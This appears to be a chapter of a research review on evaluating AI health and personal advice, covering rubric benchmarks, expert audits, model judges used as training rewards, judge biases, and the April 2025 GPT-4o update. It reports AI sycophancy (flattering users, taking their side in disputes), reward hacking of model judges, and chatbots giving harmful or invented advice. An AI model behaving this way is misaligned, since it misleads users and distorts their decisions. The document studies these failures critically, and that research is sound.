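Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had a model insert a single error into each of OpenAI o3's replies to 500 HealthBench questions, leaving the rest of the reply unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and advice to wait when the patient needed care. Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked 117 of the altered replies. In 80.3 percent of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The team then scored the original and altered versions against the same rubric.

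The two scores were most often identical. The team calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half a win. On this measure, a perfect rubric would get 1 and random scoring would get about 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, roughly the result if, for example, the original won 30 percent of the pairs, tied 60 percent and lost 10 percent. The original won most of its pairs for only three of the 13 error types.

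The rubrics did better with errors their writers could foresee. A doctor writing criteria about chest pain will think to include "tells the user to seek urgent care", which catches a reply that says to wait, but nobody can list every wrong dose a model might give. Farrow's reviewers strongly agreed that dosage errors could change a patient's treatment, but the rubrics were among the worst at detecting them. In one of the paper's examples, a dose a hundred times too high left the score practically unchanged.

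These errors were planted, and real ones may be distributed differently. No one had confirmed that the original replies were free of errors, either. But neither point explains why adding a serious error so often did not lower the score.

Looking up the claims caught some of the errors the rubrics missed. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs with tied scores and had a program split the replies into separate claims and search for evidence on each. The program picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7 percent of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5 percent of those, so it caught about 78 percent overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3 percent of the original replies. Nobody checked which of those flags were correct, so a person would still have to review them.

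### Scores higher than the doctors' own

At the launch of HealthBench, OpenAI said its models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark". The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors who wrote replies without help scored lowest. Doctors could improve replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors.

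The claim is about checklist scores. A busy doctor might send the woman something like Reply A, which tells her what matters most and scores 0.60. A model's reply that adds an explanation and some questions scores 0.90, but the additions may or may not help her. Length raises scores here, as it may have in Kumar's study, because longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases in which clinicians consult a model about their work. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark adjusts its scores for length. OpenMFM's review *HealthBench Professional* (April 2026) says that at least three physicians examined every case over three rounds. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it claimed that GPT-5.4 had beaten doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT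 for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

The extra review did not make the newer test better at detecting planted errors. In a study published in September 2026, Farrow and colleagues found that the newer test did little better than chance, probably in part because it has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in their HealthBench sample. In the same study, o3 scored 0.61 on the original benchmark. This score is the average share of available points its replies received, so it does not show what share of the replies were safe to follow.

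### The case for rubrics and the case against

The main argument for rubrics is that anyone can inspect them. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) argues that stating each criterion, its points and whether the reply met it makes judgments transparent and reproducible. A cardiologist who thinks a criterion is wrong can identify it, change it and score every model again, which she couldn't do with a psychiatrist's unexplained 3 out of 5. Developers can also apply the same criteria to next year's model without asking the doctors back, so changes in the doctors' standards don't affect the comparison, although replacing the grader model could.

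The benefit depends on how the criteria are written. *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that raters may interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on a general impression. A criterion such as "responds appropriately" leaves raters to apply their own unstated opinion of what is appropriate, which the rubric was supposed to make explicit.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that the doctors wrote and weighted the criteria without explaining why one matters more than another, and that nothing formally links the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. The weights can decide which reply scores higher. Suppose the doctors had given plain sentences 10 points instead of 2, because a frightened person must understand the message at once. Reply A would then score 20/28, or 0.71, and Reply C 18/28, or 0.64. Either weighting is defensible, and the medical facts are the same under both.

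*GAPS* proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead of having doctors write them. This would help with questions such as when to scan the head of someone on blood thinners, but much less with whether the patient's daughter should move in with him afterwards. Committees of experts also write the guidelines, so the criteria would still depend on expert judgment.

Medical practice also differs between countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, describes HealthBench as written in English and lacking guidelines specific to China. For ClinConsensus, physicians curated 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, based on Chinese practice. The benchmark gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, whereas HealthBench awards points for each criterion met. A model could therefore rank differently on the two tests even if its advice was equally good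 on both.

A rubric can be used to check whether a reply left out a listed step, made a listed mistake or missed an emergency that the doctors foresaw, but not whether they chose the right items or weights. Doctors can include criteria for tone, but they can't anticipate that a particular woman panics at the word "bleeding" or lives two hours from a hospital. Patients might also have chosen different criteria.

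### Experts who judge the whole answer

Experts can instead read each answer and judge how much harm it could do. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues did this in an audit published in BMJ Open on 14 April 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). In February 2025 they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*).

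The experts sorted the answers into three categories. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person towards ineffective treatment or harm. By this definition, a dangerous dose would count against an answer even if nobody had anticipated it.

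Almost half the answers, 49.6 percent, were problematic. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* reports that experts rated 32 percent of answers to open-ended questions as highly problematic, against 7 percent for closed questions. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Open-ended | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 51 | 75 |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 | 41 |
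| Highly problematic | 40 | 9 |
| Total | 125 | 125 |

The open-ended questions usually called for a list, so the answers contained more claims that could be wrong. If a single claim had a 7 percent chance of being highly problematic, an answer with five independent claims would have a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of containing at least one such claim. The gap may therefore reflect the number of claims rather than worse reasoning about open questions, though it still matters to users, who receive the whole answer. It also comes from only about 25 open-ended questions, each answered by five chatbots, and a few especially misleading questions could account for much of it.

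The audit found that vaccine and cancer answers were best and nutrition answers worst, but a different pair of experts rated each field, so a stricter pair in nutrition could have produced the same pattern. The comparison between open and closed questions is more reliable because the same two experts rated both kinds in their field.

These percentages are weak evidence about the mistakes people meet today. Tiller's team wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which probably raised the error rate. The versions tested included ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and Grok 2, all long since replaced (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*). A small study with newer chatbots, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8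 of 44 answers about a wrist injury and no potentially harmful advice. None of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5. But that study did not use the audit's misinformation-prone questions, so the two results can't be compared to measure how much chatbots have improved.

### When expert approval and usefulness come apart

Doctors can judge whether advice is medically sound, but the person receiving it may know better whether they can follow it. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of judgment in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, shared accounts, trackers and similar tools to watch or control a partner. They put survivors' questions, taken or adapted from research and online forums, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee.

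Two researchers from the team served as expert raters, scoring each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety after consulting about three trusted sources per question. Two of the paper's authors have formal training in supporting abuse victims and work with survivors directly. On a trial set of 30 answers, the raters reached kappas of 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. Both rated every answer in that set completely accurate, so their perfect agreement on accuracy doesn't show that they would agree about inaccurate answers, and they later found many of those.

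The raters found at least one shortcoming in 86 percent of 268 answers. Some errors would be hard for an ordinary reader to spot. The chatbots repeatedly suggested a VPN to people whose partners had put spyware on their phones. A VPN hides a user's internet address but does not help against spyware. Many answers also failed to warn that suddenly changing a phone or password could provoke the abuser.

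The team then recruited 114 people who had experienced such abuse. Each read five answers and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. The experts had rated some answers "perfect", meaning accurate, complete and safe. Participants were no more confident about following these answers than the others, and did not expect them to be easier to follow.

There were only 22 perfect answers, though, and Aimee had written just two of them. The team split the answers by chatbot and by whether they were perfect, then compared the resulting groups in pairs. With about three ratings per answer, Aimee's perfect group had roughly six. On the 0-to-3 confidence scale, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.85. The margin of error for comparing those six with about 111 ratings of GPT-4o's imperfect answers is therefore

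1.96 × 0.85 × √(1/6 + 1/111) = 0.70

The average gap in confidence between Aimee, the highest-rated chatbot, and Ruth, the lowest, was 0.37. This comparison could have missed a benefit from expert approval nearly twice that size. Pooling all 22 perfect answers against the rest would cut the margin of error to about 0.21, or somewhat more because ratings by the same person tend to be similar. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the small number of perfect answers may explain the result.

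Even a precise null result would not show that the experts were wrong, because they judged whether the advice was accurate, complete and safe, while the participants judged whether they could carry it out. More complete advice can be harder to carry out. One of Ruth's answers was 692 words long, and a participant called its advice "too many and overwhelming". The participants also agreed poorly with each other, as one might expect when their circumstances differ, for example when one person can afford a new phone plan and another has a spouse who pays the bills.

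A study would need at least 83 ratings in each of two equal-sized groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 between them. At the same rate of about three ratings per answer, that means about 26 perfect answers from each chatbot.

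## Training an advice model on the scores of model judges

The scores discussed so far were for existing replies, but developers also train models to raise such scores. A model trained this way may give better advice or only advice that scores better. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a model judge's scores and then asked people to rate the results. Harsh Kumar, the first author, also led the r/getdisciplined study.

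### Five styles of advice

The project began with a complaint about style: a good adviser comforts some people and challenges others, while chatbots mostly reassure. To measure this, a model judge scored each reply on two scales. The first runs from −1 (hard to hear) to +1 (soothing). The second runs from −2 to +2. It is positive if the reply helps the person see the situation clearly and decide for themselves, and negative if the reply placates them, gives orders or asserts things it cannot know. The two scores place a reply in one of five styles. The sample replies below are invented answers to the question about leaving a job to care for a father:

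| Style | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | Supports the person's own thinking | "No wonder you're torn. What would make either choice bearable?" |
| Stoic | Challenges the person constructively | "You say nobody else can help, but you haven't asked your sister." |
| Technician | Gives practical steps | "Ask HR about unpaid leave and check your notice period." |
| Enabler | Comforts without helping the person decide | "Follow your heart and it will all work out." |
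| Doomer | Challenges without offering a way forward | "You'll regret it either way." |

The team compared top-rated Reddit comments with replies by GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 1,280 posts. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 46 percent of the human replies as Healer, compared with 91 to nearly 100 percent of the chatbots' replies. The team calls this narrowing "persona collapse".

The size of the gap depends on the judge. Gemma, an open model from Google, labelled only 14 percent of the same human replies Healer, but 55 to 79 percent of the chatbots'. On the second scale, which separates a Stoic from a Doomer, GPT-5.4-nano matched one author's labels only 47 percent of the time. All three judges tested labelled chatbot replies Healer more often than human ones, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable.

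### Imitating people made the advice worse

An obvious remedy is to learn from human advice. AdvisorQA, a 2025 benchmark by Minbeom Kim and colleagues, had already learned a metric of helpfulness from forum users' votes. Votes are convenient because thousands of people have already cast them, but Kumar and colleagues warn that they can reward confidence, entertainment and sometimes cruelty. A metric that predicts votes well will favor the same qualities.

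The team trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate human replies, many of them top-rated comments. One version learned the reply alone. Another learned a short plan for the style and then the reply, and the last learned a reconstructed line of reasoning and then the reply. All three became about as varied as people. But where the human had written a Stoic reply, 57 to 68 percent of the imitations were Doomer. One post came from a husband who takes fatty food away from his wife because she has had her gallbladder removed. The original model called his concern "commendable". An imitation model answered: "YTA. You need to work on your attitude." (On that forum, YTA means "you're the asshole".)

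Study 1 asked people to judge the difference. The raters were English speakers in the United States, recruited on Prolific, who reported experience of giving advice. Each worked through four situations and saw six replies to each, in random order and without their sources:

- one from the original model
- two from the original model with extra instructions, either to work out first what the person needed or to follow the style of the human reply
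- three from the imitation models

Raters scored every reply from 1 to 7 on five statements, about whether its tone fitted, whether it showed an understanding of the situation, whether it was honest about risks and responsibilities, whether following it could do harm, and whether it was needlessly long. They also ranked the six replies twice, first by what the person asking would most want at that moment, and then by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting. Each rater gave 120 scores and eight rankings in total.

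The team had planned for 300 participants. It got 199 complete sessions and removed 21 people who had rushed, leaving 178. It could not apply a planned attention check because the answers were unavailable. These are the results as probabilities of superiority:

| Source | Wanted now | Longer-term help |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Original, told to plan first | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Original, told the human's style | 0.65 | 0.61 |
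| Imitation, reply only | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Imitation, plan and reply | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Imitation, reasoning and reply | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The imitations won only 23 to 26 percent of the time against the original model alone. They scored about a point and a half lower on honesty and more than a point higher on potential harm. The team had preregistered the opposite prediction, so it is unlikely to have chosen its analysis to get this result.

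None of the six replies was written by a person, so the raters were not rejecting human advice. A seven-billion-parameter model had learned the style of forum comments but not much of the judgment behind them. According to the model judges, the imitation models seriously misread 31 to 42 percent of the posts in a later sample.

### How well the judges matched the raters

Training needs far more ratings than a few hundred people can supply, so the team looked for model judges to replace them. It gave Gemma and Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the same five statements and ranking instructions as the human participants. It then compared the models' answers with those from all 199 complete sessions.

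Given two replies to the same post, the judges picked the one that most raters had ranked higher about 72 to 73 percent of the time. Their scores also correlated with people's average scores, at between 0.29 and 0.63 depending on the statement. On honesty, the correlations were only 0.32 for Gemma and 0.37 for Qwen.

Much of the agreement on pairs could come from spotting the imitation models. Six replies make 15 pairs, and 9 of them set an imitation against one of the other three. The table implies that raters preferred the other reply in about 75 percent of those 9 pairs when asked what the person would want now. A rule that always rejected the imitation, and tossed a coin for the remaining 6 pairs, would agree with an individual rater in

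(9 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.50) / 15 = 0.65

of cases. It would probably do better against the majority, which tends to be more one-sided than individuals are. Seventy-two percent is therefore a small improvement on a rule that knows nothing about advice except which models to distrust. When the team compared replies from the same source, the correlations fell to between 0.17 and 0.39.

No judge could reach 100 percent, because about five people rated each situation and five others might have produced a different majority. The team concluded that the judges were useful for comparing models, but less useful for making fine distinctions or assessing new models. Training requires judges to do both, since they must tell slightly better replies from slightly worse ones and every update produces a new model.

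### From a score to a reward

The training reward was the average of Gemma's five scores, with harm and length reversed so that higher is always better:

quality = (tone + understanding + honesty + (8 − harm) + (8 − length)) / 5

A reply with 5 for tone, 5 for understanding, 4 for honesty, 2 for harm and 3 for length gets an overall score of (5 + 5 + 4 + (8 − 2) + (8 − 3)) / 5 = 5.0. In each round of training, the model wrote eight replies to each of 16 posts, Gemma scored them, and an update made the higher-scoring replies to each post more likely. After 250 rounds, Gemma had scored 32,000 replies.

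Kumar and colleagues compared 13 training methods. The one the judges scored highest had two stages. In the first, the original model wrote six replies to each post, three of them with hints about the human reply's approach. Gemma picked the one closest in style to the human reply, and the model was trained on these picks so that it would learn people's style but use its own wording. In the second stage, the model was trained with the quality reward, which Gemma gave without access to the human reply.

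### Picking the best of 64

Before relying on these scores, the team tested what happens when someone selects hard for them. The test required no training:

1. The original model wrote 64 replies to each of 256 posts.
2. Gemma scored all 64 and picked the one it rated highest.
3. Qwen scored the same pick.
4. The team compared how much the pick beat an ordinary reply according to each judge.

If Gemma's favourite is really better, Qwen's score should rise as well. If Gemma's score is high because of some quirk of Gemma's, Qwen's should hardly move. The team ran the test once for quality and once for closeness to the style of the human reply, where zero is a perfect match and lower numbers are further away:

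| | Ordinary reply | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, scored by Gemma | 5.09 | 6.04 | 0.95 |
| Quality, scored by Qwen | 5.05 | 5.58 | 0.53 |
| Style, scored by Gemma | −1.74 | −0.94 | 0.80 |
| Style, scored by Qwen | −1.87 | −1.65 | 0.22 |

Quality rose by 0.95 on Gemma's scores and by 0.53 on Qwen's, which is 56 percent as much. Style rose by 0.80 on Gemma's scores and by 0.22 on Qwen's, or 28 percent as much. When the judges swapped roles, the percentages were 63 for quality and 20 for style. The difference between the two judges' scores also grew with the number of replies to choose from.

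It is tempting to conclude that nearly half of the quality gain came from exploiting Gemma, but a simpler explanation accounts for most of it. Every score contains some error, and the highest of 64 scores is likely to be one where the error was favourable. A second judge with different errors will give that reply a lower score, even if the model that wrote it found no trick at all. If the two judges' scores are linearly related, the expected share is

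second judge's gain / first judge's gain = r × (spread of second judge's scores / spread of first judge's scores)

where r is the correlation between their scores for replies to the same post. In a separate check the team found r = 0.59 for quality and 0.36 for style. With equal spreads, the formula predicts that Qwen would see 59 and 36 percent of the gains, not far from the 56 and 28 percent observed. The widening difference is no proof of exploitation either, since a constant share of a growing gain leaves a growing remainder.

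A developer who reports Gemma's score of 6.04 for the replies it chose overstates their quality by Qwen's standard, whether the inflated score comes from luck or from a trick. The overstatement grows as Gemma chooses from more replies.

The style score was less reliable because the judges scored each reply separately, and the scores were compared afterwards. When the team asked the judges to compare a reply directly with the human reply, reliability (r) rose from 0.36 to 0.71. According to the standard formula for averaging repeated ratings, a developer would need about seven separate scorings of each reply to reach a reliability of 0.8, but fewer than two direct comparisons. The team used direct comparisons in the first stage of its best method.

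Training on the quality reward looked safer than picking from 64 replies. Over 250 rounds, Gemma's average score rose from 5.10 to 5.48 and Qwen's from 5.05 to 5.46, so the whole gain also appeared in Qwen's scores. One likely reason is that a model can't learn Gemma's random errors about particular replies, only habits that raise scores on many posts, and both judges tend to reward the same habits. But if both judges overrate a habit, such as a confident tone, both scores will rise even if the advice is no better, and only people could show whether that had happened.

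### What people thought of the trained model

The two-stage model did much better than the original model by the judges' scores. It pushed back in 51 percent of the situations where a judge thought the person needed it, up from 13.5 percent. It also pushed back more often where the person did not need it, in 6.4 percent of situations, up from 2.0 percent. Its honesty score rose by almost a full point, and its harm score improved by about a third of a point. It also seemed less sycophantic on an outside test, where the score Gemma gave it for emotional validation fell from 4.36 to 3.57 out of 5. However, that result is not independent evidence, because Gemma had also supplied the training reward.

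In Study 2, 159 new raters with similar backgrounds compared four models: the original, one with only the style stage, one with only the quality reward, and one with both (the two-stage model). They used the same scales and rankings as in Study 1. The two-stage model outranked the original in 56.3 percent of rankings for longer-term help (95 percent interval 52.4 to 60.1). It outranked the original in 49.5 percent of rankings for what the person would want now (45.8 to 53.3), which is close to a tie but does not prove that the two are equal. The 6.8-point difference is statistically clear, so raters favored the two-stage model more for longer-term help than for what the person would want now.

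However, raters also gave the two-stage model a higher score for potential harm, by 0.21 points (0.08 to 0.34). The judges had predicted less harm. The size of the error is easier to see beside the judges' estimates for the imitation models:

| Change from the original model | Honesty, judges | Honesty, people | Harm, judges | Harm, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, reply only | −1.10 | −1.47 | +1.44 | +1.20 |
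| Imitation, plan and reply | −1.05 | −1.60 | +1.44 | +1.19 |
| Imitation, reasoning and reply | −0.80 | −1.49 | +1.18 | +1.06 |
| Style, then quality reward | +0.98 | +0.15 | −0.36 | +0.21 |

The judges got the direction of the changes right, and their size roughly right, for the imitation models, which the team had not trained on any judge's scores. But for the model trained on Gemma's scores, they overestimated the gain in honesty about sixfold and got the direction of the change in harm wrong. They similarly overestimated the honesty gain for the model trained with only the quality reward, at 0.64 compared with 0.13 in human ratings. Qwen's agreement with Gemma had not revealed these errors.

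The comparison is not perfectly fair. The judges scored replies to 1,652 posts, many more than people saw, and the figures for the two-stage model average three training runs. The two studies also used different raters and different sets of replies. Terrible imitations may have made the original look better in Study 1. All the replies in Study 2 were fairly good, which left less room for large differences. These factors could explain a smaller gain in honesty, but they don't easily explain why harm moved in opposite directions.

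Nobody has established what the raters thought was harmful. It may have been the extra pushback, since the statement they rated covers advice that could leave someone worse off emotionally as well as practically. If so, some of the harm comes from being candid. A more worrying possibility is that the raters were reacting to details the model had invented. After the style stage alone, it sometimes stated things that were not in the post. For example, it mentioned "the recent loss" to the parent of a son who had survived an overdose. By both judges' ratings, serious misreadings were somewhat more common than in the original model, at 6.2 against 4.3 percent according to Gemma and 4.7 against 1.6 percent according to Qwen.

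As in the r/getdisciplined study, both rankings are raters' predictions, because nobody followed up with the people who wrote the posts to see how the advice worked out. Study 2 therefore shows that training on Gemma's scores can modestly improve how well experienced people expect the advice to work.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A reward is also unreliable if the judge's verdict depends on something other than the reply. Evaluators sometimes run many items in one conversation to save money, so the judge sees its earlier verdicts when it judges the next item. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested how this affects simple yes-or-no judgments of whether code is ready for use, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is healthy.

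Twelve models judged 63 items, either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes", or evenly split. Each model judged each item ten times under each condition. In 15.3 percent of comparisons, a model's most common verdict after the earlier answers differed from the one it gave most often in a fresh conversation. The figure was 29 percent for code, 11 percent for comments and 6 percent for meals. A few of these reversals would happen by chance on items where a model was undecided.

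Temkit gives the overall effect as d = −0.17, where d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. By the usual conventions that is small. The paper describes it as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but its own formula implies something different. The formula is

shift = share of target verdicts after the earlier answers − share of target verdicts in a fresh conversation

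The target is "no" after mostly negative or evenly split answers, and "yes" after mostly positive ones. Converting all three results into changes in how often the models said "no" gives:

| Earlier answers | Published shift | Change in "no" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | 11 points fewer |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | 10 points fewer |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | 5 points fewer |

The models became more lenient after any earlier verdicts, and most lenient after a run of rejections. That looks more like a contrast effect than conformity. In one of the paper's examples, which fits this reading, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment about "the dumbest idea" in all ten fresh conversations and accepted it in all ten that followed mostly negative verdicts. The published average of 5 points combines shifts with opposite meanings, which partly cancel. The three shifts average about 9 points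 when counted in the same direction.

The finding about length does not depend on this question. Five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty. In a follow-up with two small models, five one-sided answers had the same effect whether they came at the start, at the end or spread through a long conversation. Temkit did not test fewer than five, so we don't know whether a single earlier verdict is enough to have this effect. One of the small models, Llama 3.2 3B, shifted somewhat further after fifty answers than after five when the test measured its probability of saying "yes" instead of its final verdict.

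The effect was more than twice as large on items where the model had been undecided in a fresh conversation (d = −0.36) as on items where it had been consistent (d = −0.15). This may be a particular problem for judging advice, where close calls are common, although the experiment included neither advice nor a seven-point scale. Evaluators can remove the effect by starting a new conversation for each item. Kumar and colleagues' quality prompt contains one post and one reply, so earlier verdicts are unlikely to explain their judges' errors.

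### Labels and stray information

A fresh conversation does not help if the irrelevant information is in the prompt itself. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between two answers to each of 100 everyday questions and between two stories for each of 100 writing prompts. They attached false labels to the texts, then swapped the labels and asked again.

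GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72 percent of the time when the first was labelled as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as coming from an unknown source made a difference of 18 points. GPT-4o favoured stories labelled "human" over those labelled "LLM" by 16 points, and Gemini did so by 22. The label experiments described earlier found a similar preference in people reading supportive messages.

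Some of the smaller differences, of 3 to 7 points, amount to only a few of the 100 pairs and could be chance. A preference for recent answers is also defensible, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but a judge that used the date for that reason should have mentioned it. None of the written justifications mentioned a label. They cited clarity or completeness instead, so a developer who read them to check for bias would have missed this one.

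Labels are easy to remove, but an advice-seeker's post contains many other details that may or may not matter. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, studied how such details affect a model's decisions, though not its judgments of other models' replies. In one experiment, five models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as the packaging, more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Reviews praising the wrong product raised that probability by 19 percentage points, and reviews criticising it raised it by 17, so most of the increase came from merely mentioning the product.

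In another experiment, on workplace decisions, Zheng and colleagues showed models accounts of things going wrong elsewhere and told them to read the material critically. The instruction reduced the effect of those accounts by about 37 percent, but did not reduce the effect of accounts of things going well. Someone judging advice about the father could delete an irrelevant remark about the colour of his car, but would first have to decide whether his old quarrel with the sister is also irrelevant.

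## Approval at the time of reading and results weeks later

Kumar and colleagues trained their model on a model judge's scores. OpenAI has also trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In April 2025, an update that drew on those ratings made the assistant so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

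OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's early assessment, that and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on clicks, then

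total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × click reward

When w is 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.74 and the flattering reply scores 0.66. When w is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The order switches when w is one third, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery and the main reward is still higher for the candid reply.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test (a comparison with the existing version), and had in-house experts talk to it at length. The evaluations looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which no test in the release process tracked. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".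 Commenting on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts (Willison, 2025).

The A/B test was a weak check because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had also used in training. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, training on those clicks will make a model flatter more and also score better in the test. Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem when they used Gemma to score a model trained on Gemma's own scores. The experts provided a different kind of evidence, but OpenAI has not reported how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and their unease about this one meant little if they felt it at every release.

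In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second account announced changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even if the A/B test looks good.
- The company is adding tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
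- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Release notes will describe known limitations.

The last four are easier to carry out than the promise about long-term satisfaction. That promise also still concerns satisfaction, which may not show whether the advice was good. For example, a man who stops speaking to his sister because ChatGPT took his side may be just as pleased with ChatGPT a year later.

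### How much approval flattery earns

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The preprint described two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States. The version published in *Science* under the same title (2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in these disputes. Each participant read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the readers. One of these experiments also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other told half the participants that a person had written it. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict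 of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a version that endorsed their actions or one that did not.

These are the differences between the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic condition, on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
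| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies higher and were less willing to apologise or make amends after reading them. Half of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault in letters they wrote to the other person during the study, compared with three quarters of the others. Telling participants that a human had written the reply raised their opinion of it, but did not significantly change how far flattery shifted their judgment of the dispute.

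The published interval for the 0.46-point advantage in quality (0.27 to 0.66) implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic condition would give a higher rating than one from the comparison condition about 59 percent of the time. Evaluators often compare assistants that differ by less than 0.46 points. For example, people saw an honesty gain of 0.15 points in the two-stage model of Kumar and colleagues. A difference in flattery could easily hide an improvement of that size or create the appearance of one.

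The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from people rewarding praise and how much from people marking down criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers also didn't establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to feel more justified. The first two experiments are therefore better evidence of distorted judgment. The researchers took all their measurements during the session, so we don't know how many people later apologised.

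Asking people whether the advice was objective might not expose the problem, since participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People can sometimes detect sycophancy, as Kumar's raters did with GPT-4o, but they may not mind it. In the donation experiment by Cheung and co-authors, participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both chatbot and human advisers.

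### How often assistants flatter

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The human rate is 0 percent only because the team selected posts with that verdict. On general advice questions, where human responses could go either way, humans endorsed the asker's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so considerably more often.

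Most of the human answers came from Reddit, and Cheung and co-authors object that people there like to argue. Their own experiment was a fairer comparison because the chatbot and the human advisers received similar instructions. Using prompts from the study by Cheng and colleagues, a model classified the chatbot as affirming the person's plan, openly or by implication, in 87 percent of conversations, and the human advisers in 47 percent. This supports the direction of the original finding, but only for one chatbot and one kind of decision.

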